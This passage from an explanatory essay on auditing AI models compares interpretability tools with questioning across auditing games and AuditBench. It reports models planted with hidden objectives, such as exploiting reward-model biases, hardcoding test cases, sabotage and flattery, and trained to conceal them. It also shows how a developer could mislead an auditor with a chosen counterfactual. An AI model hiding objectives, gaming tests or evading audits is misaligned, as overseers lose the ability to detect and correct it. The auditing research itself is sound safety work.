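The ablation changed the model's output, so the evidence for this explanation doesn't rest only on the neurons' labels. It doesn't prove that the model was treating the numbers as verses, since some "bible" neurons also respond to unrelated texts and may interfere with comparing decimals in another way. A more specific test would use pairs such as 9.2 and 9.1, where 9.2 is both the larger decimal and the later verse. If the explanation is right, the ablation should help with 9.8 and 9.11 but make little difference to these pairs.

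The example also describes a success. Measuring how much the descriptions help would require giving one group of auditors Monitor and another group only a chat window, then counting the faults each group finds.

### A model with a hidden objective

Anthropic ran an auditing game in 2025 that came closer to such a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the game, which used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted objective. The model was first trained on invented documents about a research paper that listed 52 biases of reward models, which score answers during training. One of the listed biases was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

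*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. This shows that people can find such an objective, but four teams provide little evidence about which tool helped them succeed.

AI agents can repeat the game many times. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that in an earlier Anthropic study, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained without those documents. They therefore worry that the first SAE may have worked mostly as a complicated way to search the training data. The Anthropic study also included an agent that relies on questioning and holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. This agent uncovered 7 of 10 behaviours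 planted in test models.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with a new tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). It consists of two language models. One turns a layer's activations h into a text z, and the other turns the text back into activations ĥ. Training reduces the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

so the text has to contain much of the information in the activations. The NLA describes a whole layer's activity at one token and doesn't divide it into neurons or features.

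Agents with an NLA could find the objective without access to the training data. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the NLA to the answer, and found texts that mentioned known reward-model biases. SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the test. They had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

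This is good evidence for NLAs on one model, with some qualifications. Both halves of the NLA started as copies of the audited model, so they had already learned about the biases from the invented documents, even though the NLA's own training text was neutral. An auditor of a real model would also start from copies of it. When an NLA was trained at a later layer, its explanations mentioned specific biases but not reward models. NLA explanations also include invented details, so users have to look for themes that recur across several tokens. And the researchers had changed the grading instructions to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because the earlier grader had undervalued it.

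Simple search also worked very well when agents looked in the right place. Agents that could search only the pretraining text often found the invented paper almost immediately, and adding an NLA didn't help. Agents that could also search the data from later training did worse because they mostly searched that later data.

### Comparing tools on 56 models

A single planted objective may suit one tool by chance, so Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and the other half from invented documents that described it. They then trained all the models not to confess, using a milder method for half and a stricter one for the rest.

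The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could submit ten guesses per run, and the run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model and set its system prompt, which contains general instructions. The table shows the success rates for chat alone and for several additional tools.

| Additional tool | Access it needs | Success rate |
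|---|---|---|
| None | Chat and system prompt | 35.5% |
| Continuing many raw texts | Prompts without the chat format | 58.0% |
| Generating many user messages | Control of the chat format | 53.2% |
| Starting many replies with chosen words | Control of how a reply begins | 51.6% |
| Reading summaries of automated test conversations | Chat and system prompt | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Activations | 22.3% |

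The three best tools all work by questioning the model, not by looking inside it. They rely on a second language model to write many varied prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques succeeded between 34.5% and 35.0% of the time, no better than chat alone. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never used it.

SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. They did help with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose features pointed to AI governance. But it succeeded in 15 runs with each of two questioning tools. Another model cheated on impossible programming tasks by hardcoding the test cases. The SAE features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked only general coding questions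 and missed the cheating.

A more capable agent might have made better use of these clues. The SAE tool also read activations from 50 general prompts chosen in advance, and these prompts may not activate the features behind a behaviour that appears only in particular situations. None of the 13 sets of tools included neuron descriptions, so AuditBench doesn't show whether a tool like Monitor would help.

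The results depended heavily on the training method. Continuing raw texts succeeded 86.6% of the time on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confessing. On models that had learned from conversations and received the stricter training, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Testing a tool on only one kind of planted fault could therefore make it look far more effective than it is.

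AuditBench is also a weak test for false alarms, because every model in it has a fault and nine of the agent's ten guesses can be wrong without penalty. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, included two harmless models in their test. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the harmless ones. This test was easier than AuditBench in one respect, because the sabotage models had not been trained to hide their behaviour.

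### Behaviours that nobody planted

A tool that can find planted faults may still be of little use for behaviour that arises by itself. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested this with an automated search for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations. When the search found some, an agent edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. In one case, the model Gemma made a coding error, which the agent attributed to misleading parameter names in the function. If that explanation is right, renaming the parameters should prevent the error, and the agent could check this by running the edited prompt.

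The researchers then gave another agent the conversation and one proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some agents could also use an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. None of these tools led to better predictions than reading the conversation alone, although all three had helped in earlier auditing games. This held for two audited models and three families of predicting models.

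The agents did use the tools. In the Gemma case, the NLA's text mentioned generating a random integer "between min and max", which helped the agent see that the names were misleading. In other cases, irrelevant or misleading output cancelled out the gains. The outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which were usually visible in the conversation anyway, but almost never mentioned that one caused the other.

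Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of these behaviours were simple, and that anyone who can run the model can test an edit directly. Auditors tend to look inside a model when they can't run such a test, for example to check whether it represented the conversation as a likely evaluation. The tools could be more useful in those cases. Even so, before relying on a tool's explanation of why a model did something, an auditor should check whether a careful reader of the conversation would have reached the same conclusion.

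### Prototypes for language models

These tests provide even less evidence about prototypes. PRISM clusters texts and ADAG clusters neurons, but neither groups a language model's decisions the way PCX groups those of an image classifier. A version of PCX for language models could cluster thousands of answers by the relevance of their neurons, or by their content, and show an auditor one typical conversation from each group. None of the tests described here includes such a method. The closest tool in AuditBench selected the 50 most worrying or bizarre of its test conversations rather than typical ones.

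Prototypes could work well for common behaviour, such as constant flattery, but would work less well for behaviour with a rare trigger. For example, one of the AuditBench models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. If none of the clustered conversations involved an Anthropic researcher, no prototype would show the favouritism.

The image trojans show how much PCX's results depend on the choice of data. For each trojan with a natural trigger, Casper and colleagues changed the labels of about 1 in 1,500 of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training pictures. For the fork trigger, roughly 850 pictures containing forks would have been labelled "cicada", alongside about 1,300 pictures of real cicadas. An auditor who ran PCX on this data would have a good chance of seeing a prototype full of forks. If the auditor used only clean pictures of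 cicadas, the prototypes would contain no forks.

### Access, and explanations that add nothing

An outside auditor's access limits which tools they can use. With a chat window they can ask questions, and with more control over the prompt they can use the techniques that did best on AuditBench. Neuron descriptions, SAEs and NLAs require activations, which in practice usually means having the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open model such as Llama, but the developer of a closed model decides what to share. Developers often keep training data private even when they publish the weights, though the auditing game suggests that being able to search the data can help an auditor more than a sophisticated tool.

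A developer could also keep the model secret and send the auditor an explanation with each answer. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies this arrangement mathematically. The auditor wants to know whether changing one feature alone, such as an applicant's postcode, can change the model's answer. Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of inputs that differ only in the postcode. If the answer changes for 1% of pairs, the auditor needs about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of seeing a change.

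For a linear classifier, which answers according to the sign of w · x + b, a single counterfactual explanation is enough. This explanation gives the closest input that would receive a different answer. Suppose the features are income, postcode and debt, the weights w are (3, 0, −4), and b is 0. An applicant with x = (2, 7, 4) scores 6 − 16 = −10 and is rejected. The closest point on the boundary between acceptance and rejection is

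x′ = x − (w · x / ‖w‖²) w = (2, 7, 4) + 0.4 · (3, 0, −4) = (3.2, 7, 2.4)

The shortest route to the boundary always runs parallel to the weights, so it changes each input in proportion to its weight. Here income and debt have changed but the postcode hasn't, so the auditor learns from one answer that the postcode has a weight of zero.

Another kind of explanation, an anchor, gives a region around the input in which the model's answer stays the same. In the worst case, the auditor learns nothing from it beyond the prediction. If b is 0, doubling or halving every feature of the rejected applicant can't change the sign of the score, so an anchor that contains only such multiples of x is accurate but covers only applicants the auditor would already know are rejected. In experiments by Yadav and colleagues, more typical anchors considerably reduced the number of questions an auditor had to ask.

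The theorems cover linear classifiers and decision trees, which are much simpler than neural networks. They assume that the auditor already knows which feature to suspect and that the developer answers truthfully. An auditor can partly check a counterfactual by submitting an input just beyond the boundary and seeing whether the answer changes. That wouldn't prove that the counterfactual is the closest input that changes the answer, so a dishonest developer could hide the model's use of the postcode by choosing a more distant one that leaves the postcode unchanged.
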